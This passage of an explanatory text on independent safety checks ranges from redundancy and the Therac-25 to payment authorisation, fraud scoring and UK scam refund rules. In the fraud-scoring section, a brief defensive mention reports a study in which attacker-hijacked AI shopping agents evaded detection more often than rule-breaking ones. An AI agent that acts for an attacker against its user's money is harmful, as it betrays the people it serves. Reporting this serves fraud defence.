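| Two channels, β = 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

If β is 0.1, adding a second channel makes the protection about nine times as reliable, whereas two fully independent channels would make it 150 times as reliable. A third identical channel adds almost nothing. Reducing β to 0.01, for example by using a different kind of sensor, helps far more.

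The model's weak point is β, which engineers seldom have enough data to measure for a particular system because shared failures are rare. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, they instead make a structured judgement, scoring a design on features such as physical separation and diversity and converting the score into a β that is usually between 1% and 10%. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel, which would be too pessimistic for a fault that affects two channels out of three.

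The same reasoning applies to a controller and the layer that checks it. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the checker misses one dangerous command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in a million hours. If a tenth of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the checker, one gets through about every 10,000 hours, and improving the checker's code can't change that figure much.

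### Programs written by separate teams

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes. One answer is *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The system's reliability depends on how often the programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each student worked alone on the same task, a simplified missile-defence program that analyses radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the outputs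 with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right at least 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their observed rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed. Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward arrangements of points.

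Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained in 1985 why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. The probability that two programs both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over all inputs. The first term is the rate of double failures if the programs failed independently, and the second measures how much the difficulty varies. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000.

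Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his colleagues objected that the experiment hadn't followed the careful development process the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had never claimed that N-version programming was useless.

Their data do show a benefit. If three of the 27 programs, chosen at random, had voted, the majority would have been wrong on average in about 37 of a million cases, against about 702 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, although the majority would have failed only about once in a million cases if the programs had failed independently. Whether the improvement justifies writing the program three times depends on the cost and on what one team could achieve by spending the same money on testing.

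The students' programs were small, so the factor of 19 can't be assumed to hold for an airliner. The qualitative result is more robust, because Eckhardt and Lee's argument assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that joint failures become less likely if the teams use different methods and so find different inputs hard. Two such programs could even fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This supports Airbus's practice of using different processors and suppliers as well as separate programmers, but engineers can't use the result to measure how diverse a particular pair of designs is.

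None of this protects against a mistake in the specification, because every team follows the same one. In the Qantas 72 case, a second team that correctly implemented the 1.2-second rule would have reproduced the fault.

### Separating protection from control

A nuclear reactor has a control system, which runs it from day to day, and a protection system, the enforcement layer, which shuts it down if measurements reach dangerous values. General Design Criterion 24, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power reactors, requires designers to separate the two. If any single part of the control system fails, or any single part shared by both systems, what remains of the protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

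The criterion allows a sensor to be shared, but sets stricter requirements when it is. Suppose three sensors measure the water level in a steam generator, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two read low. To save money, the designer also connects the first sensor to the control system, which regulates the flow of water. If that sensor sticks at a high reading, the control system reduces the flow and the real level falls. The same fault has caused the low level and prevented one of the three protection channels from detecting it.

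Two good sensors remain, so the reactor would still shut down. But US standards require protection to still work after one more failure, and if a second sensor fails, only one is left to read low. The designer must therefore add a fourth sensor or give the control system its own sensor.

The 737 MAX had the arrangement this rule is meant to exclude, because one sensor drove the automatic commands and disrupted the pilots who were supposed to correct them. Fly-by-wire aircraft generally would have difficulty meeting the rule, because the same computers interpret the pilot's commands and limit them. Reactors can meet it more easily, partly because they have a relatively safe state, shutdown, which a separate and simple system can bring about by dropping the control rods, although the fuel still needs cooling afterwards. An aircraft has no such state, and even a Simplex backup will often depend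 on the same sensors as the controller it replaces.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented this. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks, so the computer that set up the beam also checked whether the setup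 was safe.

In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. Part of the system was then set for X-rays and part for electrons. An inexperienced operator would have been too slow to trigger the fault, which is one reason testing hadn't revealed it.

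A different error caused the accident in Yakima, Washington. A routine ran repeatedly while the operator set up a treatment, and the software checked the turntable's position only if a one-byte variable was not zero. The routine added 1 to this variable on every pass instead of setting it to 1. Because a byte can hold values only up to 255, the variable returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The software therefore failed to meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

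After the Texas accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20's software contained the same editing error as the Therac-25's. When students using the Therac-20 triggered it, they blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, but hardware interlocks kept the beam from coming on in a dangerous configuration. The error had gone unnoticed for years because the interlocks made it harmless. AECL had reused software from the Therac-20 in the Therac-25, but that software's good record was partly due to the interlocks.

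AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, a figure for which Leveson and Turner could find no justification. They argue that fixing individual bugs would never have been enough, because complex software always has more of them. Among other changes, AECL eventually added a separate hardware circuit to shut off the beam and a sensor that reported the turntable's position independently of the existing switches.

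## Payment authorisation: tying approval to the exact transaction

A bank has to assume that a payment request may come from a thief who has the customer's password. Besides checking who is logged in, it compares the request with its own records. For many online payments, it also requires an approval code that works only for that amount and payee.

### From order to settlement

A chip-card payment in a shop goes through five steps:

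1. The merchant's terminal sends the amount to the chip, and the customer enters a PIN.
2. The chip calculates a short code from the amount, the date, a counter and a random number from the terminal. It uses a secret key that it shares with the card's issuer, which is usually the customer's bank.
3. The merchant's bank forwards the request and the code to the issuer through the card network.
4. The issuer recalculates the code to confirm that the genuine card took part. It then checks the card's status, the customer's balance or credit, and any limits. If the payment passes, the issuer approves it and reserves the money.
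5. The merchant later submits the final amount. The issuer charges the customer, and the banks settle what they owe each other.

Bank transfers involve fewer parties. The Council of the EU's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026) contains the agreed text of a new payments directive. Under that text, the payer places an order, and the payer's bank checks that the payer has authorised and authenticated it. The bank then validates the order, and only after that moves the money.

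| | Chip card in a shop | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the intent | The merchant enters the amount and the customer agrees to it | The customer enters the amount and the payee's account |
| Who authenticates | The chip or the issuer checks the PIN, and the issuer checks the chip's code | The customer's bank |
| Who gives permission | The issuer | The customer's bank |
| Checks that payer and merchant can't alter | Balance or credit, card status, the issuer's limits, blocked types of merchant | Balance, the bank's limits, blocked payees |
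| When the money moves | Usually a day or more later | Within seconds for an instant transfer, otherwise usually by the next business day |

"Authorised" has two meanings in payments. In the card business, the issuer authorises a payment by approving it. In EU payment law, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, so a bank can approve a payment that is unauthorised under that law.

A spending limit belongs in the table only if the requester can't change it. Many banking apps let customers raise their own daily limit, so a thief who has logged in can raise it too. Such a limit protects the account only if raising it requires a fresh approval or a waiting period.

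The chip's code normally covers the amount but not the merchant's identity. The customer reads the amount on the merchant's screen, so a tampered terminal could display £10 while sending £100 to the chip for approval, and the issuer would receive a genuine code for £100. The final amount can also differ from the approved one, for instance when a customer adds a tip in a restaurant.

### Dynamic linking

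EU law requires *strong customer authentication* for most electronic payments. The customer must supply at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) also requires *dynamic linking* for remote payments, which carry a higher risk of fraud. This means the authentication must link the transaction to a particular amount and payee.

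The regulation's chapter *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication* requires that the payer be aware of the amount and the payee. The approval code must be specific to both, and the bank may accept it only for that amount and payee. Changing either one invalidates the code.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options. One common method uses a secret key k, stored both in the customer's phone and at the bank:

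code = MAC(k, amount, payee, n)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output nobody can feasibly calculate without the key. The number n differs for every payment, so a thief can't reuse an old code for a second payment of the same amount to the same payee.

Suppose Anna uses her laptop to order a transfer of €500 to her landlord, whose account number ends in 3104. Her phone displays the amount and the account, she approves with her fingerprint, and the phone calculates a code. Malicious software on the laptop then changes the payee to an account ending in 8250. (The codes below are invented.)

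| | Amount | Account ending | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anna approved | €500 | 3104 | 418302 |
| What the bank receives | €500 | 8250 | 418302 |
| What the bank calculates from the order it received | €500 | 8250 | 907551 |

The codes don't match, so the bank refuses the payment. The software can't calculate the right code without the key. If it guesses a six-digit code, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the regulation requires the bank to block access after at most five failed attempts in a row.

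The software could instead change the payee before Anna approves. The bank would then send the altered payment to her phone, which would show the account ending in 8250. If she approved without reading it, the phone would produce a valid code for the thief's payment. Dynamic linking guarantees that the bank makes the payment shown on the phone, but only Anna can tell whether it is the one she wanted.

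The display must also show the payment actually being approved. *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, a page by OneSpan, which sells such systems, describes a banking app that shows the payment, checks the customer's fingerprint or face, and calculates the code. If Anna places the order on the same phone, software that controls the phone could show her one payee while getting approval for another. Using two devices makes this common-cause failure less likely. Banks can also keep the key and the display in a protected part of the phone.

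Some banks send the payment details and the code by text message. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question put to the European Banking Authority, describes this method, in which the customer is supposed to check the details before using the code. Customers can easily skip this check, since they can copy the six digits without reading the rest.

For a batch of payments, such as a company payroll, the code must be specific to the total amount and to all the payees. According to another question to the EBA, one file may contain thousands of account numbers. A computer can easily calculate a code over the whole file, but the person approving it can't realistically check every account. A dishonest employee could replace a colleague's account number with their own before the approval without changing the total.

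A thief can also get the customer to hand over the code. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a Polish woman selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to "confirm the sale". It led to an imitation of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. According to European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law*, the thief also tricked her into revealing a confirmation code sent by text, and transferred 3,000 zlotys, about €705. The bank refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent.

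On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, normally by the end of the next business day, even if the customer was grossly negligent. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the customer and reports them to the authorities. After paying the refund, the bank can try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove the gross negligence. The European Law Blog notes that the court took it as given that the payment was unauthorised, and that a record of someone using the customer's credentials isn't enough to prove gross negligence. Legally, then, a valid code is evidence of what the customer intended, and the bank bears the initial loss if that evidence is misleading.

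### Checking the payee's name

Dynamic linking doesn't help if the customer starts with the wrong account number. Suppose a thief emails Anna a copy of her landlord's invoice with a different account number on it. She enters that number, her phone displays it, and the approval is valid.

*Verification of payee* checks whether the name the customer expects matches the holder of the account. Anna's bank sends the name and account number to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records and replies that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match. Anna sees the result before she approves the payment. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025.

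The name on the account is trusted data, because neither Anna nor whoever wrote the false invoice can change it. But the check normally produces a warning, which Anna can ignore, so it is closer to Boeing's soft limits than to a hard limit. A bank that refused every mismatch would block many legitimate payments, for example to a plumber who trades under one name and banks under another. The check also can't stop a customer who has been deceived into paying someone whose real name they know.

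The EU's proposed Payment Services Regulation would extend name checks to transfers that the existing rules don't cover, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The proposal would also require banks to refund some customers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank.

None of this is law yet. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a political agreement in November 2025. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The remaining steps are a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament had not yet voted when Legal 500's article appeared on 19 November. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report, says the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so they are unlikely to bind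 banks before mid-2028. Until then, the 2018 rules on dynamic linking continue to apply.

### Two people for one payment

Businesses have long used *separation of duties* to stop a single employee from stealing money. One person enters a payment and another approves it, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless approver.

The strict version gives each employee only one of the two roles. In an office with two clerks and one approver, payments stop whenever the approver is ill. A more flexible version lets everyone do both jobs, but never on the same payment:

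the person who entered payment x ≠ the person who approves payment x

Any two of the three employees can then keep payments going. The system has to record who entered each payment and cancel the approval if anyone edits the payment afterwards. Otherwise a clerk could get approval for £200 to a stationery supplier and then change the account number.

This protection depends on the two people acting independently. If they share a password, or the approver clicks through 80 payments without checking them, the second signature adds little.

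David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned such business practices into a security model. Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, but in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) they argued that businesses mainly need their records to be correct.

Anderson's access matrix specifies what a user may do to a file. Under Clark and Wilson's model, a user can change important records only through approved procedures. Each permission is therefore a triple: a user, a procedure, and the records on which that user may run it. For example, a clerk may run "transfer between accounts" on the customer ledger but may not open the ledger in a text editor.

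Suppose accounts A and B contain £500 and £300. The transfer procedure takes £100 from A and adds £100 to B, leaving £400 in each, so the total is still £800. If a clerk could edit the ledger directly, they might add £100 to B without taking anything from A. The total would then be £900, even though no one had paid in the extra £100.

In the model, people *certify* that each procedure keeps valid records valid, logs enough to reconstruct what happened, and converts outside input into valid data or rejects it. They also check that the list of triples separates duties properly. The computer *enforces* the list by authenticating each user and refusing any change that doesn't go through a permitted procedure. Someone who can certify a procedure or change its permissions may not run it, because they could otherwise approve a procedure that lets them steal.

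Other procedures check that the records are valid at a given moment, for instance that the ledger balances. *Commercial Security*, a textbook account, points out that a business can also check its records against a count of its stock or money. The count can reveal theft, because a ledger can balance and still list stolen goods.

Certification is the model's weak point, because the computer can't determine whether the certifiers were right. If they approve a transfer procedure that rounds every payment in the programmer's favour, the system will enforce its use. The rules may also be stricter than necessary. Nash and Poland, of the consultancy Gamma Secure Systems, found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy, including separation of duties, but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's rules.

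### Positive pay

A cheque records the payer's declared intent on paper that other people handle. A thief can alter the amount or the payee's name, or print a false cheque with a real account number. *Positive pay*, a service that many American banks sell to businesses, compares the cheque with a separate record.

When a company issues cheques, it sends the bank a list of their numbers and amounts. If the list includes cheque 1047 for $850 and someone presents it for $8,500, the bank refers the cheque to the company, which decides whether to pay. The bank also refers cheques whose numbers aren't on the list, and it can detect a second attempt to cash the same cheque.

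The list protects only the details it contains. If it gives numbers and amounts but no names, a thief can change the payee's name and the cheque will still pass. The company and the bank must also agree what happens if nobody at the company answers by the deadline. Returning the cheque fails closed, but it may leave an honest supplier unpaid. And if the thief works in the accounts department and can add a false cheque to the list, the bank's check won't catch it, because the cheque will match the list.

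### Knight Capital: a check in the wrong place

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes because nothing checked its orders as they left for the market. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what happened in its order against the firm. Knight's automated router received 212 small customer orders. It was supposed to split them up, send the pieces to stock exchanges, and stop once it had bought or sold the requested number of shares.

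The router still contained an old, unused function. When Knight installed new software, a technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and that morning's orders activated the old function there. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it hadn't meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold, and its loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

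The 212 customer orders were legitimate, so checking them before they reached the router wouldn't have helped. Knight had a tool that monitored risk, but Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that the tool wasn't linked to order entry. It couldn't stop orders when the firm exceeded its financial limits. Employees had to notice the problem and work out what to do, and they made it worse when they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

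The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the point immediately before orders went to the market, and none that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple version of that comparison would allow a new order only if

shares already traded + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer asked for

This works like the cap on a running total of payments, but it counts shares instead of money. The check would have had to count the trades itself from the exchanges' confirmations. If it had used the router's count, it would have had the same error.

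Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required brokers with direct access to the market to control the risks of that access. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that these controls must address erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that exceed pre-set credit and capital limits. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself instead of leaving them to the customer. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

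### Bangladesh Bank: records the thieves could change

In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the network of Bangladesh's central bank used it to send payment orders for nearly $1 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh keeps some of its dollars. The orders travelled over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. They came from the central bank's own system with valid credentials, so they appeared genuine to the New York Fed.

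The New York Fed held back most of them but paid out about $101 million. Some $20 million sent to Sri Lanka was recovered. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft.

The central bank should have been able to discover the false orders by comparing its payment records with what its staff had approved, but the thieves controlled the system that held those records. They interfered with the stored messages and the printed confirmations, which delayed the discovery. Separation of duties doesn't help here either, because a thief who controls both employees' computers can act as both of them.

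SWIFT later began offering its customers daily reports of their payment messages, compiled from SWIFT's own records and delivered separately from the payment system, so a thief inside a bank's network can't easily change them. The reports arrive after the payments have gone out, too late to block them, but the bank may still have time to ask for the money back.

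## Fraud scoring: judging payments that pass the rules

A payment can be theft even if it comes from the right card, carries a valid approval code and stays within every limit. The card issuer's records show what the customer can afford but not what they want to buy today, so the issuer estimates this from behaviour. It calculates a *fraud score* for each payment, usually the estimated probability that the payment is fraudulent, and treats high-scoring payments differently.

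According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, criminals commonly get round the rules by tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which they use to add a customer's card to a digital wallet or to approve a single purchase. In 2025 criminals used stolen card details for remote purchases in almost 3.2 million cases, the most on record, with an average loss of £132. A spending limit low enough to block a £132 purchase would also block many people's weekly shop.

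### From a payment to a score

A scoring system handles a card payment in four steps, usually while the customer waits:

1. It collects facts about the payment, such as the amount, time, shop and device, and about the customer's history, such as their usual spending and whether they have paid this shop before.
2. A statistical model combines these facts into a probability of fraud. Engineers have trained the model on past payments, each labelled as fraudulent or genuine.
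3. The system compares the probability with thresholds set by the bank.
4. It approves the payment, declines it or challenges it. A challenge may be a message asking the customer to confirm, or a hold until an employee has looked at the payment.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud are 1 to 999 before the system looks at anything else. This payment comes from an unfamiliar device, which is ten times as common among fraudulent payments as among genuine ones. The payee is new (four times as common), and the amount is unusually large (three times). If these signals are independent, the system can multiply the odds by 10 × 4 × 3 = 120. The odds become 120 to 999, a probability of 10.7%. Without the unfamiliar device they would be 12 to 999, or 1.2%. (All these numbers are invented.)

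Real signals overlap. A customer on holiday visits new shops, buys things at odd hours and spends more than usual, so multiplying the signals would count the same holiday three times. Banks therefore often use models that learn how signals combine, such as *gradient-boosted trees*, which add up the results of many small decision trees.

Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a model of this kind on synthetic payments. Adding facts about customers' past behaviour raised its F1 score from 52.12% to 67.49%. F1 combines *recall*, the share of frauds the model catches, with *precision*, the share of its alerts that are fraud.

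The same system also checked simulated AI agents against their spending limits and permitted purchases. It caught every agent that exceeded its permissions, but only 72% of legitimate agents that an attacker had taken over. That gap is plausible because a hijacked agent may not break any written rule. The percentages may not carry over to real payments.

A fraud score also differs from the policies a reference monitor usually applies because it can't meet Anderson's third requirement. Nobody can read through hundreds of decision trees and establish that they work in all cases, so a bank can only measure how often the score is wrong.

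### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent payments (its recall) and flags 1% of the genuine ones (its false alarm rate).

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

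Only 800 of the 10,790 alerts, or 7.4%, are fraud. The detector correctly clears 99% of genuine payments, but genuine payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, so the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the frauds it catches. For half the alerts to be fraud at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

The fraud rate matters just as much. If only one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent, the same detector would catch 80 frauds and flag 9,999 genuine payments, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be fraud.

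### Choosing the threshold

Whether 12 false refusals for each fraud stopped is too many depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C the cost of refusing a genuine payment, and L the loss from approving a fraudulent one. Declining has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and approving has an expected cost of pL. The bank should decline when

pL > (1 − p)C

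which rearranges to

p > p* = C/(C + L)

If C is £5 and L is £200, p* is 5/205, or 2.4%, so the bank should refuse even a payment that is 97% likely to be genuine. Declining all 10,790 flagged payments in the example would prevent £160,000 of fraud and cost £49,950 in false refusals. If C were £20, the false refusals would cost £199,800, more than the fraud prevented.

L depends on the amount at stake. For a £20 payment p* is 20%, and for a £2,000 payment it is about 0.25%, so a bank with a single threshold will be too strict with small payments or too lax with large ones. The score also has to be a true probability. Because real fraud cases are scarce, engineers often add extra ones to the training data, and the model then overstates the risk until they correct for it.

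The bank's third option is to challenge the customer. Suppose a challenge costs £1 in annoyance and staff time, and 30% of fraudulent payments get through it anyway. Its expected cost is 1 + 0.3 × 200p, or 1 + 60p, which makes it the cheapest option when p is between 0.7% and 6.2%. The bank should approve payments below that range and decline those above it. It would therefore decline the payment from an unfamiliar device, at 10.7%, and challenge the otherwise identical one, at 1.2%.

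C is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The issuer loses a small fee and perhaps a customer who switches to another card. The shop loses the sale, and the customer may be stranded at a hotel desk. If the issuer counts only its own losses, it will set the threshold too low for everyone else.

### Measured rates

Fraud on UK cards came to £594.9 million in 2025. UK Finance gives a fraud-to-turnover ratio of 0.057 without stating the unit. It must be a percentage, equal to 57p in every £1,000, since that implies about £1 trillion of card spending.

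This counts only the fraud that succeeded. Banks stopped another £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud, so the attempts came to roughly 0.18% of spending. That is not far from the one in 1,000 used above, although the earlier figure was a share of the number of payments rather than their value.

Bank transfers have a lower fraud rate. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), estimates that scams in which customers send the money themselves took £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system. The Payments Association (2026) cites a European Banking Authority and European Central Bank report that counted €2.5 billion of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe.

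False refusals are much harder to find in published figures. UK Finance says that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud (a recall figure) without creating friction for consumers. It doesn't report how many genuine payments they refused. A bank could stop every fraud by refusing every payment, so the 70p figure can't be judged on its own.

Researchers with access to a bank's data have done better. In 2018 Roy Wedge of MIT and colleagues tested a model on 1.85 million card transactions from a large bank and reported 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. They also cited estimates that only one in five payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that about one customer in six had had a valid payment declined in the previous year. Those estimates are old and their basis is unclear, but the one-in-five figure is consistent with the base-rate arithmetic.

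### Learning from incomplete records

A fraud model learns from labelled payments, but the bank's decisions determine which payments get reliable labels. If the bank declines a payment, it may never find out whether the customer wanted to make it. Suppose the model wrongly treats an online shop as risky and the bank declines every payment to it. No genuine payments go through, so the next model has no evidence that the old one was wrong.

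A bank can get some of that evidence by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise decline. If it approved 1% of the flagged payments in the earlier example, about eight of the roughly 108 approved would be fraudulent, at a cost of £1,600. Engineers would then count each of the 108 a hundred times in training, because it represents a hundred similar payments. However, approving payments the bank suspects are theft is hard to defend to the victims, even when the bank refunds them.

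Labels also arrive late, because a fraudulent payment looks genuine in the bank's data until the customer reports it. Card fraud may go unreported until the next statement. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to Frontier Economics, which cites a claims firm's 594 cases. If a model is trained on last month's payments, many of the scams among them will therefore be labelled as genuine.

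In 2018 Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied both problems with more than 75 million card transactions. Investigators check some alerts within days, but these are by definition unusual payments. The labels for ordinary payments become final much later. The researchers got better results by training separate models on the two groups and combining their scores than by mixing the data.

Fraudsters also change their methods in response to the controls. Over about a decade, the average loss per case of remote card purchase fraud has fallen by more than half, while the number of cases has more than doubled. UK Finance says stronger authentication has reduced the loss per case. Thieves may also be keeping their purchases small enough to look ordinary, which would produce the same pattern.

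A patient thief can change the data behind the score. Nobody outside the bank can edit a payment history, but a thief who controls an account can add to it by making small payments to a new payee for a month, so that the payee is familiar by the time of the large payment.

### When the customer really orders the payment

In *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives the customer into sending the money. The customer logs in, enters the account number, reads the correct amount and payee on the phone, and approves. The payment matches the customer's declared intent and is permitted, but it is still theft. Dynamic linking and spending limits don't detect it, because the customer is mistaken only about who will get the money or what it is for.

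UK customers lost £576.4 million this way in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, in about 248,000 cases. Unauthorised fraud cost more, at £703.4 million, but was falling. UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups, and a check on the payee's name helps with only one of them:

| | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The customer means to pay someone genuine, but the criminal substitutes another account | The customer pays the person they meant to pay, who is a criminal |
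| Examples | False invoices, callers posing as the bank or police | Non-existent goods, investments, romances |
| Losses in 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |
| Could a name check reveal it? | Often | Rarely |

Redirection accounted for over half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025. Name checks and warnings probably contributed to that fall, but the data don't show how much of it came from criminals switching to methods that work better.

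A challenge is also much less effective here than against a stolen card. A cardholder asked about a purchase they didn't make will say no, but a customer who believes in an investment will confirm the payment, and the criminal may have told them to expect the bank's questions. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average. The early ones are often small, and they make the payee count as familiar in later scoring.

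A person can sometimes judge a payment that the score can't. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 went back to their bank branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A staff member called the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, and they arrested two people. Branch staff made 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme in 2025, and UK Finance credits it with preventing £58.8 million of losses. However, most customers don't pay in a branch.

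The bank that receives the money has different evidence, though until recently it had little financial reason to look at it. A newly opened account that takes in payments from 15 strangers and is emptied within minutes looks suspicious whatever the senders believe.

### The reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, UK payment providers have had to reimburse most consumers who fall for APP scams on domestic transfers. The sending and receiving providers each pay half. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and a provider may deduct an excess of up to £100. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the cap was going to be £415,000 until parts of the banking industry objected. The lower cap still covers more than 99% of eligible claims.

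Providers can reject a claim if the customer was complicit or very careless. The rule doesn't cover international payments, and it generally doesn't cover payments to crypto exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts. Customers have 13 months to claim.

The rule changes L in the threshold formula. Suppose a suspicious transfer is worth £2,000 and C is still £5. If the customer bears the whole loss, L is zero for the bank and p* is 100%, so the bank has no financial reason to stop the payment. If the bank owes half, L is about £1,000 and p* falls to 0.5%. Many banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code, so their thresholds should have fallen less, but the incentive was new for receiving banks.

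Victims have got more of their money back. PSR (2026) reports that providers returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims up to March 2026. Frontier Economics found that the share returned of all APP losses over Faster Payments, including those outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. The share at individual providers ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of that spread comes from differences in how they record claims.

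The rule's effect on fraud is less certain. Frontier's main estimate is that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, from their 2023 level.

| | 2023 | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| APP losses per £1 million sent over Faster Payments | £181 | £116 |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses to international APP scams, personal accounts | £21 million | £60 million (2025) |
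| Losses to APP scams through crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million (2025) |

This seems to conflict with UK Finance's 19% increase. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance (2026) counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the payment happened. Many investment scams in the 2025 claims figures probably began before the rule. UK Finance objects that Frontier's method misses scams that victims discover late. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier counted only scams reported within six months, but it accepts that it can't yet tell what happened to investment scams, which made up 38% of APP losses in 2025.

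There was no control group either, because the rule applied to every provider at once. Frontier relies partly on fraud having fallen most at the providers where it had been highest. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by at most 23%. Stronger incentives would produce that pattern, but so would chance, since a more normal year tends to follow an unusually bad one. Better evidence comes from the providers themselves, which told Frontier that the rule had led them to add payment holds, behavioural scoring and monitoring of incoming money.

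Frontier estimates that the rule costs providers an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, where scam losses rose by £39 million over the same period. If the rule caused about three-quarters of that rise, the net benefit disappears even on the lower cost estimate. Frontier couldn't measure how much of the rise the rule caused. It also notes that domestic fraud might have grown without the rule, which would make the benefit larger.

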